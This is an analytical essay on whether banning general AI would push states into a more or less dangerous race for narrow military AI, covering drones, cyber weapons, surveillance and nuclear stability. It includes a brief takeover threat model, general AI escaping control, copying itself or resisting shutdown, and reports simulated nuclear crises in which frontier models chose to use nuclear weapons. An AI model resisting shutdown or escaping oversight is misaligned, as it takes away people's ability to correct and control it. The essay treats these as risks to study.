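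Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control".

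The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a commander to order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

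In either version, the understanding is closest to a declaration without checks, and it covers how armed forces use AI rather than the building of general AI. Bessent also said American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

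### Early signs of displacement

Staff would probably move to military AI before budgets did, since an engineer can change jobs in weeks while Congress takes months to approve spending. Some signs of the shift could appear before a ban took effect, as commanders tell legislators what they want in return for supporting it. Any of these signs could also have a cause other than the ban.

| Early sign | Other possible causes |
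|---|---|
| Requests for drones or cyber weapons rise above plans made before the talks | A war, or a new government |
| Researchers from frontier companies join defence firms soon after the ban | Higher defence pay, or lay-offs after a fall in AI investment |
| Armed forces rent data centres that companies had used for training | Earlier plans such as the Pentagon's AI Arsenal |
| Commanders ask for new weapons as the price of supporting the ban | Ordinary bargaining over budgets |

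Comparing the United States and China with countries that have no frontier developers would help isolate a ban's effect, because a ban would free few researchers or chips in those other countries. Suppose American and Chinese spending on narrow military AI had been growing by 20 per cent a year and grew by 35 per cent in the year after a ban. If growth in the other countries rose from 20 to 30 per cent over the same period, a shared cause such as a new war would probably explain ten of the 15 extra percentage points. The ban might explain the other five, or $5 billion if the two countries had been spending $100 billion. This could underestimate the ban's effect if the other countries were arming in response to the American and Chinese build-up.

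These trends are already changing, so analysts would need to record them before a ban. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that geopolitical tension and governments' wish for their own technology may soon let more countries challenge the United States and China in AI. If so, military investment would keep rising in many places with or without a ban on general AI.

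Secret work on general AI should look different from a shift to narrow military AI. One chip can train a model to recognise ships in a couple of hours, so targeting alone would not explain a programme that drew enough power for 100,000 chips and employed hundreds of language-model researchers. The programme might be running existing models for intelligence analysis, which the draft treaty allows. If inspectors could rule that out, the most likely explanation would be that the state was still building general AI.

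## Would a race confined to narrow military AI be safer?

A race for narrow military AI would count against a ban on general AI only if it were more dangerous than the race it replaced. People who fear losing control of superintelligence mostly think the narrow race would be safer, but some researchers who study autonomous weapons think it would lead states to fight more often.

### The case that it would be safer

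Scher and colleagues separate the risks of people using AI as a tool from the risk of AI that no longer obeys anyone. As a tool, AI could destabilise economies, reward first strikes, help terrorists make biological weapons, and let a few people dominate everyone else. The results could be unprecedented catastrophes, but "humanity can probably survive them". An AI that took power for itself would leave people no chance to recover, and could plausibly cause human extinction.

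Many AI researchers take that danger seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions and are now three years old.

Narrow systems lack the open-ended goals that could lead an AI to escape human control. A program that recognises tanks labels images, and copying itself or resisting shutdown would not help it do that. A drone that uses the program can kill the wrong people, but its commander can ground it.

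Rival states also have decades of practice deterring one another's weapons. A race confined to narrow military AI would also give researchers time to learn how to control general AI. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Some of the experience with controlling other weapons would not carry over to military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can tell a drone flown by a person from an identical one flown by software. New START, another arms control treaty, expired in February 2026.

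### The case that it would be a new danger

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons make it politically easier to go to war, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. Two equally strong states could start small clashes more readily, and any of these might escalate.

This argument holds even if the weapons work as intended and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. If they cut deaths in each war by a third, total deaths would still rise once the number of wars grew by more than half. Better weapons would make the problem worse, since leaders would be more willing to use them.

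A ban on general AI would do little to stop such weapons. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in coordinated swarms, runs on a module that performs 100 trillion operations a second, about 2% of the threshold for American export controls in 2023. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules based on a model's scale miss the most likely military danger, cheap systems that reliably destroy expensive ones.

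But in their warning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare a world with many autonomous weapons to one with few. Rendall and colleagues say that states racing to build general AI would build these weapons too, and faster. The weapons would count against a ban only to the extent that it led states to build more of them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that developers keep large general models out of weapons, because such models make it easier to build machines that fight without any people nearby. This recommendation fits a ban on general AI.

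### Autonomous weapons

Most evidence on whether machines make war more likely comes from remotely piloted drones. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven war games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team planned the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that were told the crew had died recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three strike recommendations all came from the teams that had lost a crew.

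In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says drones lead countries to use force in more situations, but these confrontations do not necessarily escalate. For example, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries tried to shoot them down without starting a wider fight. Lin-Greenberg considers it an open question what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

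More frequent clashes could therefore raise or lower the risk of a great-power war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the risk by multiplying four factors: how many smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. They do not estimate the result, but illustrative numbers show how it can change:

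| Case | Conflicts | Great powers join | Pressure to escalate | Calming fails | Expected great-power wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few autonomous weapons | 60 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 |
| More conflicts, but less pressure in each | 90 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.0225 |
| The same, with less time for diplomacy | 90 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.045 |

The starting number is close to the 61 conflicts involving states that researchers counted in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Lin-Greenberg's findings support the second row. The third row shows how losing time for diplomacy could outweigh that benefit.

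Evidence on whether autonomous weapons would make the public accept more wars is mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country and finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering its economic cost or raising its political benefits. But in its survey, robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that earlier studies may have overstated how much drones increase support for fighting.

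The speed of automated responses could be more dangerous than public indifference. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which armies program millions of drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a border. Each response crosses another border and triggers the next, until the exchange becomes a global war that kills almost everyone. The drones need only fixed rules, so the scenario challenges the claim that humanity would survive a race confined to narrow AI. However, the scenario comes with no estimate of its probability, and governments could stop the escalation by requiring a human order before any drone crossed a border.

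Tests of general models provide little evidence about how drones with narrow AI would behave. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had frontier models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the scenarios, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026). A target-recognition program could not make that choice, because it only labels images. But the draft treaty would let armies keep existing general models, so these results would still matter if commanders relied on such models for advice.

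American forces used Maven to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, so the war is evidence about a system that combines narrow and general AI. Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets".

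*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab that day, killing more than 170 people. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site, once a naval facility, had changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found that the military had missed the analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI.

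Semafor adds that automation lets armed forces carry out more strikes. Suppose officers approve 100 targets a day without software and get 2 per cent wrong, but approve 1,000 a day with it and get 1 per cent wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from two a day to ten. Official figures cited by Amnesty International USA put civilian deaths from the air strikes on Iran at 2,362 or more, but they do not show how many resulted from AI-assisted targeting.

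### Cyber operations

Cyber weapons could make a crisis more dangerous because they work in secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then expect to win. A state that found an intruder in its nuclear command network might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing to block a retaliatory strike.

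Attackers may also gain an advantage before defenders can adapt. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then when AI can attack unsecured ones. If AI tools find 100 flaws a month and each takes three months to fix, about 300 are unfixed at any time. If the tools start finding 1,000 a month, the number rises to 3,000 unless repairs speed up too.

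The recent evidence comes mainly from general models. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) points to flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model and thinks attackers could use such flaws to delay or confuse a missile-warning system, though probably not to take it over. OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which build general models, disclosed weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

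Narrow tools can search for known types of flaw, but finding a way through an unfamiliar network takes a wider range of skills. A ban on general AI would therefore slow the development of the most worrying cyber weapons more than that of drones, though rivals could still use existing models against each other.

Cyberattacks can also replace more violent responses. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

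### Surveillance

Surveillance could threaten a rival's nuclear forces as well as a government's own citizens. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping some of its weapons where an enemy can't find them. *AI and ISR* suggests that a moderately large group of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where a country would hide mobile missiles. Picking out the launchers in the satellite images is a narrow task, so a ban on general AI would leave it legal. Like MIRVs, this permitted technology could make a first strike more attractive.

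*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that nuclear powers fearing such a strike would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous warnings seriously. The tracking would not need to work perfectly for this to happen, as long as leaders believed it might.

A successful strike would still be very hard. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, and that each can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all. The defender could also use decoys, jam sensors and corrupt the attacker's data.

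Pimpale describes a more serious threat, but it depends largely on general AI. If AI did most of the engineering work behind satellites, missiles and interceptors, the leading country might build them for a tenth of today's cost by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot afford to keep up, but it can if an interceptor costs $100,000. A country that could stop most of the missiles that survived its first strike would have less reason to fear retaliation. A ban on general AI would slow this change.

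Automatic nuclear retaliation doesn't need general AI. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as "Dead Hand", during the Cold War. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, which might tempt leaders to try it. Other uses of AI could make nuclear forces safer. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that some experts expect AI to improve early warning, which could reduce false alarms.

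At home, surveillance could help a government stay in power without broad support. A ruler who depends on thousands of police officers and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. Facial recognition cameras and drones that can follow people reduce that dependence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 14 models of attack drone whose specifications suggest they can target individuals. The chips freed up by a ban on general AI could also make such surveillance cheaper.

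Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That is a good reason to prefer a ban, but surveillance could still do harm. They treat loss of control as a special danger partly because nobody could reverse it, and a well-equipped police state might also last a very long time. But governments have reasons to watch their citizens even when they aren't racing a rival, so a ban might add little to the surveillance they would have built anyway.

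### What the two sides disagree about

They disagree most about the chance of losing control of general AI. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

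They also disagree about great-power war. Someone who thinks such a war is unlikely, with or without more drones, has little reason to fear displacement. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that the race for general AI is itself a cause of war. A state might attack before its rival gained a lasting advantage, and the race could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

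Narrow military work may lead states back to general AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect specialised models to be easier to perfect and to fit into existing forces, which suggests that armies could do without general ones. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that armed forces may want general models in weapons too. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace*, Amodei refused because he considered frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. If specialised weapons kept failing in situations their designers had not foreseen, armies would have a reason to seek an exemption from the ban or to hide general AI work inside a weapons programme.

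### A comparison of total risk

A simple calculation shows how much depends on each of these disagreements. Suppose that over ten years there are two possible catastrophes, loss of control of general AI and nuclear war between great powers. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − c)(1 − w)

Here c is the chance of losing control of AI and w is the chance of war. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that in a race for general AI, c is 10 per cent and w is 5 per cent. Suppose also that a ban cuts c to 2 per cent, because a fifth of the original risk remains through cheating or through narrow work that leads back to general AI, and that the shift to racing for narrow military AI raises w to 8 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

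| Assumption | Total risk in a general AI race | Total risk in a narrow race | Safer race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 14.5% | 9.8% | Narrow |
| Chance of losing control in a general race is 2%, not 10% | 6.9% | 8.4% | General |
| Chance of war in a narrow race is 15%, not 8% | 14.5% | 16.7% | General |
| Four-fifths of the control risk returns, not one-fifth | 14.5% | 15.4% | General |
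| Chance of war in a general race is 8%, not 5% | 17.2% | 9.8% | Narrow |

Any of the three disagreements can reverse the answer. With the other numbers unchanged, the narrow race stops being safer if the chance of losing control in a general race falls below about 3.9 per cent, if the chance of war in the narrow race rises above about 12.8 per cent, or if more than about 71 per cent of the control risk returns.

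The last row of the table is especially important because, if both races carry the same risk of war, the narrow race is safer whenever the ban removes any of the risk of losing control. To show that a ban would make things worse, critics need evidence that a narrow race would make war more likely than a general race would, and the drone studies don't compare the two.

The calculation also assumes the two catastrophes are equally bad. If nuclear war were only a tenth as bad as losing control, the narrow race would be preferable once the chance of losing control in a general race exceeded about 0.4 per cent. Someone who expects most people to survive a nuclear war can therefore favour a ban while thinking losing control is very unlikely.

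A temporary ban is harder to justify. Suppose the narrow race lasts ten years and states then build general AI. The delay lowers total risk only if researchers use it to cut the chance of later losing control from 10 per cent to below about 5.2 per cent. This comparison leaves out wars after the first ten years in both cases.
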